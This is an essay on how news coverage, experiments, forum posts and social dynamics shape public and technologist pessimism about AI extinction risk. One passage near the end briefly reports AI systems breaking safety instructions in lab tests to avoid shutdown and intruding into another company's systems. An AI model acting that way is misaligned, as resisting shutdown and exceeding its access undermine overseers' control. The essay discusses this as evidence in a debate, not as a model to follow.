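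News coverage of AI and public opinion about it often match. Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious* reports on a study of 19 countries in which audiences in Saudi Arabia, China and South Korea showed the most trust and excitement about AI, and their domestic media were also optimistic. Hopeful news could make people hopeful, but editors also write to suit their readers' existing views.

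### What holds people's attention

Warnings of extinction seem to have held little public attention, at least until late 2025. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letter, the extinction statement and the AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment. Search data avoid the prompting that affects polls, but they may miss people who have just read a long article about extinction and feel no need to look it up.

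Trippenbach and colleagues then tested which messages might move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

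Because respondents had to choose, the scores are relative, and most readers could still find the lowest-scoring theme alarming. The test measured which messages people found compelling, not whether they became more worried or signed anything. Three messages are a small sample of what campaigners could write on a theme, and one unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

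Trippenbach and colleagues, who want campaigners to mobilise the public around everyday harms, explain the result with older findings from psychology. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The message test can't show which, if any, of these explanations is right. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, is hard to reconcile with any of them, because it dealt with mass death and still affected opinion and policy. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. They also suggest that the AI safety community misjudges the public because its members are unusually able to face warnings about mortality and act on them.

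### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics complain that extinction warnings get too much attention. Voters and legislators can follow only so many problems, and a biased hiring program looks trivial next to the end of humanity. Companies may also prefer that people debate what their products might do one day rather than what they are doing now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and asked for discussion of actual risks instead. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, made the same objection during the September alarm. She argued that a choice between apocalypse and redemption leads people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while technology executives grow very rich.

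The objection depends on causal claims that need evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the version in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the speed of development then made people afraid. More investment also need not distract from present harms. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well distract from those harms.

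It is easier to test whether the warnings distract ordinary readers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with its opening text, about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style would not affect the results.

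Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how great their impact would be. The table gives the average difference between the people who read about existential risk and the control group. Bold figures are statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that a few would look significant by chance.

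| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines about catastrophe made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause one. The average answer rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale, the same as if 28 in every 100 readers had moved up one point and the rest had not changed their answers. The effect on a ten-point version of the question in the third study was no longer statistically significant after the correction.

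Most ratings for immediate harms rose slightly, whereas they should have fallen if such headlines distracted people. The exception is a drop of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed significance (adjusted P = 0.051; the usual threshold is 0.05). This drop is the best evidence in the data for the objection, but it did not recur in the third and largest study. That study's published P value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

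Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, so some may have taken "existential" to mean something milder than the death of everyone.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates this result when it says that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments tested only individuals, just after they had read five headlines. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The post does make a fair point about bias, since Hoes called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper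 and is unlikely to have been trying to vindicate them.

Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so discussion of extinction could crowd out other subjects there even if it doesn't in readers' minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments don't settle this question or the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a UK House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

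### The book and the Harvard talk

The most prominent recent attempt to persuade the public directly is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments should stop the development of superintelligence. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical re-examination, traces the book's case to a chain of reasoning from I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have goals that are fatal to humans. El Louadi also reads the book as predicting disaster within a decade, although the book's title claims only that everyone would die if anyone built such a system.

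Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI poses an existential risk but doubt that the message of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* will persuade people. They expect a statement as stark as the title to catch people's attention but also trigger their defences against thoughts of death, so that most dismiss it. Six months after publication, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy introduced Soares, the book's co-author, as someone who had not moved on when the rest of the world had. Neither that prediction nor that introduction measures the book's effect. YouGov polled people about extinction in October 2025, a month after publication, but earlier polls had asked different questions, so the results can't show whether worry rose.

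More direct evidence comes from a talk that Soares gave at Harvard on 11 March 2026, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Soares made his case for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

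About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed a survey both before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but because the ranges are wide, a few people crossing a boundary can move the median by a whole range. Kestin and Soares estimate that the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, while 29 went up and 6 went down.

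The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority had little room to grow, and went from 93% to 96%. Strong agreement rose more, from 73% to 85%. The changes in estimated risk depended on how much people said they had already heard or read about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
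| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers changed their views most, as one would expect of people hearing an argument for the first time. Those who already knew the arguments had presumably taken them into account beforehand. There were too few experts to say much about them, since their 20% is two people. Asking about familiarity only after the event was also a flaw, because people whom the talk had surprised may have concluded that they hadn't known much before it. If so, some of them counted as newcomers because the talk had persuaded them.

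The survey shows that answers shifted during the evening, mostly in one direction. If people had been wavering at random between neighbouring ranges, about as many would have gone down as up. But the survey can't show how much of the shift was due to the arguments. An hour of thinking about extinction in a room full of worried people might raise anyone's estimate, and some may have wanted to give the answer the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. To separate these effects, the organisers would have needed a control group, such as people who had wanted to attend but were randomly assigned to a talk on something else. Forty people answered only the first survey. If the unconvinced were more likely to leave without filling in the second, the 89 overstate the change.

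The audience was self-selected, which a control group would not have fixed. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with this title, and 93% of them already thought extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. People who stayed at home might have found the talk less persuasive, or more persuasive because more of them would have been new to the subject. The survey also doesn't show that the audience became better informed. Confidence rose along with the estimates, and among people with a little familiarity it rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but an hour with a skilled advocate could raise confidence whether or not the advocate was right.

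Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, reports much larger effects from shorter texts. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them his friends and relatives, one of four explanations of AI risk. They spent about three minutes on the whole task. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks. But there was no control group, and Wilson asked people whether the reading had changed their concern instead of measuring it before and after. They could choose from three degrees of "more concerned" and only one of "less concerned", which hints at the expected answer. A story about humanity gradually losing control had the largest reported effect, but the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

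### Whether messages explain the polls

American concern about AI jumped in the months when people were first trying ChatGPT, reading about its effect on jobs and hearing that AI might kill them. Because all this happened together, the polls can't separate the causes. In the years since, concern has stayed level even as extinction warnings faded from the news, which suggests that the warnings weren't keeping it high. Their effect could have lasted for years, but the experiments give no reason to expect that, since Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up and the Harvard audience answered its second survey the same evening.

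The measured effects also look small as an explanation for public worry. Reading five alarming stories in a row moved paid participants by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ordinary readers may go weeks without seeing that many, although years of repeated exposure could add up to more than any experiment has measured. The amount of coverage doesn't match the pattern of worry very well either. Allaham and colleagues found existential risks in 9.1% of the harm-related articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones, but in the United States it was liberals whose fear of extinction later grew. The articles came from many countries and stop in 2024, so this mismatch is only weak evidence.

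Worry about jobs fits the polls better than worry about extinction does. Americans grew more pessimistic about employment between 2024 and 2026, mostly while extinction was out of the news. Overall concern has grown fastest among people under 30, who are also the most likely to be looking for a first job. Concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, which would be odd if everyone were responding to the same warnings about extinction. Jobs also came first when Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages.

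Personal use of AI is a less plausible explanation for public worry. Most people who use chatbots find them helpful, which should reassure them, though a useful tool can also make a worker fear for her job. News about jobs is itself a form of media influence, so it isn't a competing explanation. Many people who fear for employment have lost no work to AI and may have got that fear from headlines. A fair comparison would give some people stories about layoffs and others stories about extinction, then question both groups again a month later.

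Extinction warnings are a more plausible explanation for the polls about extinction. In the experiments, they most clearly affected whether people believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Politico and Quinnipiac asked a similar question in September 2026, when the warnings were back in the news.

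## How pessimism spreads among technologists

Many technologists who fear AI have known the arguments for years, talk to other worried people at work and at parties, and try new models as soon as they come out. Such a group may become more pessimistic because the evidence has worsened, because its members copy someone they admire, or because the optimistic members leave. Counting the worried people would not show which of these had happened.

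### The "Death with Dignity" post

On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that the new strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, was to help humanity "die with dignity". He believed that nobody had a workable plan for alignment and that the chance of survival rounded to 0%. People find it hard to keep working at such odds, since doubling a tiny chance still leaves a tiny chance. Yudkowsky suggested that they aim for a goal they could achieve, which was for humanity to make a more serious attempt to save itself before it died.

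He measured dignity in "bits". A project earns one bit by doubling the odds of survival, which are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit. Raising it from 50% to 67% also earns about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, although this increase in the chance of survival is well over a hundred times as large. The scale lets people compare plans that all look hopeless.

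Most of the post consists of questions and answers about how to behave when things look desperate. Yudkowsky warned readers not to act as though a clever scheme will work just because everyone will die otherwise. He thought people who do this once will do it again when they face the next unwelcome fact. Each added assumption makes a plan less likely to work. If a plan needs three independent assumptions that are each 20% likely, the chance that all three hold is only 0.8%. He also told readers not to lie to keep people calm, and not to abandon their ethics for schemes that would fail anyway.

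An imaginary reader in the post asks whether it is an April Fool's joke and gets an evasive answer. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply from the same month, treats most of the post as serious because Yudkowsky had often used the phrase in discussions in late 2021.

The post asserts that the chance of survival is near zero but gives little of the reasoning. Yudkowsky set out his reasoning about two months later in *AGI Ruin*. He allowed that people might solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but he feared that the first critical attempt has to succeed. He noted that researchers spent decades building neural networks with a complicated mathematical function before they found that a much simpler one worked better. In his view, alignment may also have simple solutions, but researchers won't have decades to find them.

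### How readers reacted

*A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom*, which appeared on LessWrong within two weeks of Yudkowsky's post, describes the reaction. Some people called for "fire alarms", others decided to go into alignment research, and the forum received many more posts about AI. The guide attributes this to both the post and the impressive new results that several AI labs had published in the same fortnight, so nobody can say how much of the reaction was due to Yudkowsky.

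Readers reported different reactions to the post. One commenter on the guide had first felt seriously worried in 2018, and said that the post had revived old fears without revealing any new danger. A commenter on the post itself wrote that he considered the same scenario most likely as Yudkowsky and MIRI did, whatever it was, because their reasoning had seemed very good whenever he could examine it. Another resolved to work on alignment after reading the post and a technical report on strategies that don't work. Several people upvoted the post while disagreeing with it, including one who put the chance of success at about 30%, so its popularity overstates how many people accepted the forecast.

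Some people objected to the attitude. One of the most discussed replies opened with an obscenity and said that talk of dying with dignity amounted to giving up, whatever the odds. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's strategy but rejects his framing, because the phrase makes most people think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting. Its author added in the comments that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. This is a second-hand report about one person, and the author was unsure how large the effect was.

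Others rejected the estimate. A commenter on the *Quick Guide* called Yudkowsky a pessimistic outlier even among alignment experts in his own circle, and thought he had been much more confident than accurate. The commenter believed the most common view on LessWrong had moved from "pretty worried" to a probability of disaster above 40%. They attributed such large shifts mostly to Yudkowsky's cultural influence, and partly to selection and "internet cabin fever". This was one person's impression, and no survey from that month exists to check it.

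### Deference to respected figures

Nobody can check everything, so deferring to experts is often sensible, but it is harder when the experts disagree. One long-time LessWrong reader commented on the *Quick Guide* that most of the forum's commenters seemed to be telling him he was going to die and should borrow money for a degree in machine learning, and that he couldn't judge whether they were right. Another commenter replied that reading the right blogs could probably put him in the same state of mind about hyperinflation.

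Respected people can also spread calm. In *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech for a Secular Solstice gathering, the speaker recalls that Yudkowsky and others he respected had begun saying that humanity would not survive. But "officially" he agreed with Paul Christiano, Carl Shulman and Scott Aaronson, who thought the chances were fairly good. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a guest on the 80,000 Hours podcast in June 2026, is also less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. A newcomer who wants to defer to an alignment researcher can find one with almost any level of alarm.

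Some people dismiss warnings about AI because of who is making them. A commenter on the April post described a brother who decided not to worry about advanced AI because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cult-like following. Neither the brother nor the reader who adopted MIRI's forecast had assessed the arguments.

People close to Yudkowsky may seem to agree with him out of deference to a famous man, but they may also have been persuaded by private arguments that outsiders could not see. One person strongly upvoted the April post after seeing an unpublished list of Yudkowsky's arguments that he would have given months of his life to read. The *Quick Guide* leaned towards Yudkowsky's view for a similar reason, since its author had heard more of his reasoning than most people had.

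### How an information cascade starts

People who can see others' conclusions but not their reasons may end up in an information cascade. In a standard model from economics, people decide one after another whether a claim is true, for example that AI will cause a catastrophe. Each person has a private hunch that is right 60% of the time and sees what everyone before them decided. They go with the balance of this evidence, or with their own hunch if the evidence is tied.

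The first person has only her own hunch. The second follows his own too, because even if it conflicts with her choice, the evidence is only tied. Suppose both say "catastrophe". Even if the third person's hunch is that all will be well, it is outnumbered two to one, so she also says "catastrophe". Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her own hunch. The fourth person is in the same position, and so is everyone after him. If the first two disagree, the next two start afresh, and a cascade begins as soon as one answer leads by two.

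The chance that it settles on the wrong answer can be worked out by taking people in pairs:

- Both hunches are right in 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6).
- Both are wrong in 16% (0.4 × 0.4).
- The two disagree in the remaining 48%, and the next pair decides.

The first pair to agree is therefore wrong in 16 out of every 52 cases, or about 31%. Cascades start quickly, with a 97% chance that one is under way after ten people.

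A person who relied on her own hunch would be wrong 40% of the time. Copying others does slightly better, but it wastes nearly all of what the group's members know. If 101 people voted in secret, each following their own hunch, the majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A cascade of any size, even a million people, is about as reliable as a secret vote among five.

The calculation is the same if the first two people are calm. If AI is dangerous, there is a 31% chance that everyone will agree it is safe. *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (Tobes, 2024), a memoir of several years in and around London's AI safety circles, describes a similar case from another field. In a Westminster pub in late January 2020, an accomplished government economist told colleagues that the new virus in China was mostly media hype, and several of them agreed. Tobes suspected that even a small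 chance of a pandemic might justify a strong response, but he felt a little reassured and kept quiet, so anyone listening would have heard no doubts.

The model describes LessWrong poorly in one respect, because people there publish their reasons at great length, and a reader who follows them learns more than a yes or a no. The risk is that readers count the same reasoning many times. Ten posts that all rely on *AGI Ruin* contain little more evidence than *AGI Ruin* does, though a reader may feel that ten people have independently reached the same conclusion.

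Cascades are also fragile. However many people have joined one, it rests on a lead of two hunches, so new public evidence worth two hunches the other way would cancel it. A group that is pessimistic because of a cascade could therefore become optimistic quickly, and a calm group could panic just as fast.

### Who joins, who stays and whom they meet

A community can become more pessimistic without anyone changing their mind. Imagine 100 people, half of whom put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and half at 50%. Their average is 30%. If 25 of the optimists get bored and move to other work, the average among those who remain is about 37%.

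Tobes met someone who had moved in the other direction. In 2021, a doctoral student in machine learning said he was frightened of AI, nobody in his lab took the danger seriously, and he felt lonely and a bit crazy. A year later he had quit the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. His departure slightly lowered the average level of worry in the lab. If he then joined an AI safety group, he would have raised or lowered the average there, depending on whether he was more or less worried than its members.

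Frontier labs may select for optimism about alignment, because people who consider the work hopeless or harmful have less reason to join or stay. This could be one reason insiders are relatively hopeful, but it is equally possible that they are hopeful because of what they have learned on the job. Selection also can't explain people who say they changed their minds in April 2022.

Once people have joined, they hear a lot from one another. Tobes first heard that human-level AI was coming soon from a Google DeepMind researcher, on a countryside retreat with about 20 effective altruists, and didn't really believe it. After many other surprising conversations about AI, Tobes decided to read more, and in 2018 listened to an audiobook of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The conversations led Tobes to the book, so even in one person's life it is hard to separate the influence of other people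 from that of argument.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field can cut itself off from outside criticism. According to the researcher David Krueger, many safety researchers believe they need to be inside a company to work on the best models, although some company employees report having little more access than academics. Researchers who expect human-level AI soon are also reluctant to spend time writing papers. As a result, fewer outsiders examine their work or challenge their forecasts, which could reinforce those forecasts. But close-knit communities can also spread corrections. The *Quick Guide*, which urged people to form their own views and noted the lack of consensus, circulated on the same forum as the post that had alarmed them.

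### The workplace without pensions

The title of Tobes's memoir comes from a conversation in a London kitchen in the summer of 2022. An alignment researcher cheerfully explained a plan to build a small AI that people could fully understand, then use it to check that a superintelligence shared human values. He compared this to creating Godzilla to fight Mega-Godzilla. Later he mentioned that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it.

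This is weak evidence about the workplace. Tobes heard it from one employee at a party, doesn't name the organisation and admits to a so-so memory. The title is also an exaggeration, since people who pay the minimum still contribute something.

After a researcher told him that colleagues were saving less, Tobes wondered for weeks whether to do the same. His reaction is evidence of how a belief can spread. The researcher had given no new argument for catastrophe, but hearing what people do with their money can be more persuasive than an argument because it suggests that they really believe what they say.

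Skipping a pension doesn't show how pessimistic someone is about AI. If savings are useless after a catastrophe and otherwise keep their value, a 25% chance of catastrophe before retirement cuts the expected value of £100 in a pension to £75. With a tax incentive, saving could still be worthwhile. At 75%, the value falls to £25, and spending the money now looks much more attractive. Someone who expected AI to make everybody rich might also skip the pension, as might someone saving for a deposit on a flat.

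New evidence can also turn people against saving for retirement. In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the memoir *No one in my org puts money in their pension*, one reader regretted every contribution to an Australian-style "super" fund after that week's news, mainly the release of Google's Gemini 1.5 model and, to a lesser extent, OpenAI's video generator Sora. The commenter's median forecast for powerful AI had hardly moved, but a long wait now seemed less likely. The two releases showed only that AI was improving quickly. To regret saving, the commenter also needed a view about what powerful AI would do, and that view may have come from the community.

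### Status from gloom and from calm

People might also adopt a view because it earns respect. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky described himself as a pessimist, "that is, a realist", and suggested that people who preferred to believe the reassuring experts would be happier and more productive. In a community that prides itself on facing unpleasant truths, this framing makes optimism sound like a weakness.

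In other groups, people gain more status by staying calm than by worrying. When one of Tobes's housemates began stockpiling soup in early 2020 on the advice of internet rationality forums, the others rolled their eyes. The doctoral student's colleagues treated his fears as science fiction. A technologist in the student's lab would have had good social reasons to keep any worries private.

These examples show that people can be rewarded for either pessimism or optimism, but not that the rewards changed what anyone believed. Motives are also hard to check. A critic can easily accuse any pessimist of wanting to look brave or any optimist of wanting to look sensible, but neither accusation has any bearing on how dangerous AI is.

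### Shumer's warning about jobs

Two essays in February 2026, both mainly about work and the economy rather than extinction, spread pessimism about AI far beyond the AI safety community. Matt Shumer, the chief executive of the AI company OthersideAI, published "Something Big Is Happening" on his blog on 9 February. It drew more than 80 million views on X within days, according to *Something Big Is Happening — But Not What You Think* (Losey, 2026). *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (QOSHE, 2026) gives 73 million by that Thursday and warns that X's figures are not always reliable.

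*Something big is happening in AI — and most people will be blindsided* (Shumer, 2026), a shortened version published in *Fortune*, compares the current moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed everyone's lives. Shumer had been giving friends and family a "polite, cocktail-party version" of his views because the honest one made him sound mad. His main evidence is his own job, in which he describes an app to an AI, leaves his computer for four hours, and returns to find that the AI has written and tested it better than he could have. He expects law, finance, medicine and other office work to go the same way, and cites AI developers who say this will take one to five years.

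Shumer is a credible source on software because he had watched the tools improve as he used them daily. His case for other professions is weaker. It relies on developers' forecasts and on lawyers he knows, such as a managing partner who uses AI for hours a day. He also mentions that frightened investors had cut the value of software companies by $1 trillion in a week. That drop is partly evidence of other people's fear, and if investors sold because of warnings like his, citing it to support a new warning counts the same fear twice.

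He also stood to gain from the essay, which recommends following him on X for advice about the best models and ends by asking readers to share it with someone they care about. Brown, in *AI Industry’s Big Flaw*, reads it as a rallying cry for people to adopt AI faster. Alongside its warnings, much of the essay is practical advice, such as spending an hour a day experimenting with AI and building up savings.

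Losey, a lawyer, agreed that something big was happening but put more weight on human judgement. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, were much more hostile. They argued that anyone who opens with a deadly pandemic is bound to cause fear, whatever their intent, and that fear leads people to miss opportunities and legislators to clamp down. They also saw a contradiction between Shumer's claim that a few hundred researchers are shaping the future and his claim that anyone can now build an app. These claims are mostly compatible, since a person can use a product without having any say in what its makers build next. Their examples of AI helping patients and veterans are also compatible with Shumer's forecast about jobs.

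### Citrini's imaginary crash

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah as a memo from June 2028. The preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38%.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes the imaginary crisis in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. AI agents replace well-paid office workers, and companies spend the savings on more AI, which replaces more workers. The people who lose their jobs spend less and default on their mortgages. Software companies also default on their debts because customers can now build their own programs. Output keeps growing, but the income goes to the owners of computing power rather than to ordinary consumers.

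On the Monday after the essay's publication, the Dow Jones index fell 800 points. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. The economist Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, thought the essay might have played a role even though it contained no new facts. He compared it to Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which alarmed listeners already anxious about the Depression and the approach of war. Investors in February 2026 were uneasy about tariffs and a possible attack on Iran, so the essay was at most one cause among several.

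Fortune (2026) quotes Paul Donovan, chief economist at UBS Global Wealth Management, as saying that people judge the economy through the "sensationalized media output of their smartphone". But a fall in prices doesn't show that investors believed the essay. An investor who thought it was nonsense could still sell if she expected others to panic, and her sale would look like fear to them.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. It argued that if companies tried to automate everything at once, computing power would become more expensive until people were cheaper for some tasks. It also argued that owners of AI would spend, invest or pay tax on their profits, so the money would stay in the economy. Krugman similarly argued that cheaper goods leave other people with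 more to spend. He could think of no case in which technological disruption of an industry had caused a general crisis. The only way he could see it happening was if the people who lost out were deep in debt, and he saw no evidence of that.

These replies are stronger against the crash than against the job losses. Job advertisements from early 2026 can't show what later models will do. Lichtenberg also reports a partial defence of the essay based on the "Engels' pause", a period in industrialising Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Bank of America analysts saw a similar pattern in the United States, with profits growing faster than wages. A long pause like this could hurt many workers even without a crash.

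Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, a response to Citrini's essay *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, starts from the same premise but ends in prosperity. That both scenarios can be written shows how little a consistent story proves. The LessWrong post that introduced Citrini's essay to the forum described it as an interesting perspective from an outsider who didn't normally take part in debates there. Independent agreement is valuable because it can't be a product of the forum's own habits. But Citrini had said it wasn't making a prediction, so readers who counted the essay as further support for pessimism were treating a scenario as a forecast.

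### What a p(doom) reveals and hides

In AI circles, p(doom) has become a conversation starter as well as an estimate. At an event on AI governance that Tobes organised in London in June 2023, guests stuck notes on a wall chart to show how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was and how soon they expected artificial general intelligence. The largest cluster of notes was around a 25% chance and 20 years, and the second largest was around 75% and seven years.

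The chart showed a disagreement that vague words would have hidden, since people in both clusters could truthfully have said they were "very worried". A number also lets others challenge an estimate and notice later if someone has changed their mind. As the *Quick Guide* commenter who called Yudkowsky an outlier observed, a 10% risk is ample cause for concern, but the difference between 10% and 90% may matter a great deal for decisions such as choosing a career.

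Guests could see the earlier notes before they placed their own, so a nervous newcomer could easily have put theirs near a cluster. There were two clusters, which suggests that guests didn't simply copy the first few arrivals, although the clusters could also have been two groups of friends. Collecting the notes in a box and putting them up together would have kept guests from seeing other notes first.

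People can also give a probability without having settled on a view. Tobes and a friend spent an afternoon in March 2023 trying to work out what they thought. One argument was that new technologies usually turn out well and none has ever wiped out humanity. The other was that intelligence is the main source of power in the world, and that many indigenous peoples have met sudden disaster at the hands of more powerful strangers. Part of Tobes felt that things would be fine and part felt that they would be terrible. The result was "So maybe like 20%?" Someone hearing only the 20% might take it for a considered view that the risk is moderate, but it was closer to a compromise between two opposite views.

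People may also arrive at a similar p(doom) for different reasons, or change their reasons without changing the number. MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop the development of frontier AI. Those changes push p(doom) in opposite directions. A policymaker who saw only the number would not learn that MIRI now saw more hope in a treaty than in research.

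Averaging people's estimates can mislead a listener when those people have already adjusted their numbers to one another's. Suppose that Anna's estimate is 50%, while Ben and Chloe would each say 10% if asked alone. Anna speaks first. Ben averages her figure with his own and says 30%. Chloe averages 50%, 30% and her own 10%, and also says 30%. The three stated figures average about 37%, while the private ones average about 23%, because Anna's opinion is included in all three stated figures. If Anna had been the only optimist, speaking first would have pulled the group's average down by the same amount.

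### Contagion or evidence

Some people in the AI safety community suspect that its pessimism is self-reinforcing. One wrote on LessWrong that part of him feared it was a kind of group mental illness, in which anxious people reinforced one another's predictions. He added that the case for worry seemed sound to him in calmer moments. Another commenter on the *Quick Guide* wondered whether the forum's members would be amazed in 20 years that people so proud of their reasoning had expected the end of the world, as so many religions had before them.

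Other members point to what AI systems have done. Models have improved very quickly, and by 2026 some systems had broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown, and OpenAI's systems had intruded into Hugging Face. Capability gains bring the possible danger closer, while misbehaviour bears more directly on whether developers can control what they build. Both make worry more reasonable than it was in 2022. But events in 2026 can't explain why people became pessimistic in April 2022, though they may support the conclusion those people reached.

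The gap between LessWrong and the wider field gives some support to the suspicion that pessimism spreads by contagion. AI researchers' median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, well below the 40% that the commenter attributed to the forum a year earlier. Both groups had access to the same public evidence about AI, so something else must explain the difference, such as selection, social influence or familiarity with particular arguments. If the explanation is familiarity with the arguments, the forum could be better informed than the field, and even a belief that spreads by contagion may be true.

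A survey that followed the same people for several years would help most. It would ask for private estimates of one precisely defined outcome by a fixed date, and would keep in touch with people who left the community. If the average rose mainly because optimists had left, the cause would be selection. If individuals' estimates rose, their timing could help separate evidence from influence. A rise after a surprising model release that no famous person commented on would suggest that people were responding to evidence, while a rise after a gloomy statement in a quiet month for research would suggest influence. April 2022 can't separate the two because a surprising release and a gloomy statement coincided.

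Researchers could also compare people with similar technical knowledge but different friends. If evidence drives pessimism, engineers who never read LessWrong should change their views about as much after a major AI result as engineers who read it daily. A difference could reflect either social influence or the arguments people read on the forum. Researchers could separate these effects by giving all participants the same arguments and showing a random half other people's p(doom) before asking for their own.

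A person who weighs evidence properly can't expect to become more pessimistic over the next year. If she knew that coming news would raise her estimate of the risk from 50% to 70%, she should already be at 70%. Over many people and many kinds of news, estimates should therefore fall about as readily as they rise. A community that became more pessimistic after bad news but never more hopeful after good news would be biased, even if each change seemed reasonable at the time.

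Some beliefs behind a p(doom) can be checked long before any catastrophe. In 2022, the *Quick Guide* recommended two examples: a bet offer that listed specific things its authors did not expect AI to do soon, and an essay on what 2026 would look like. If pessimists' forecasts of this kind have been more accurate than optimists', their model of AI progress deserves to be taken more seriously. This would be weaker support for their views on extinction, because someone can correctly predict AI's capabilities and still be wrong about whether people can control it.

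## How one resignation in September 2026 set off public alarm

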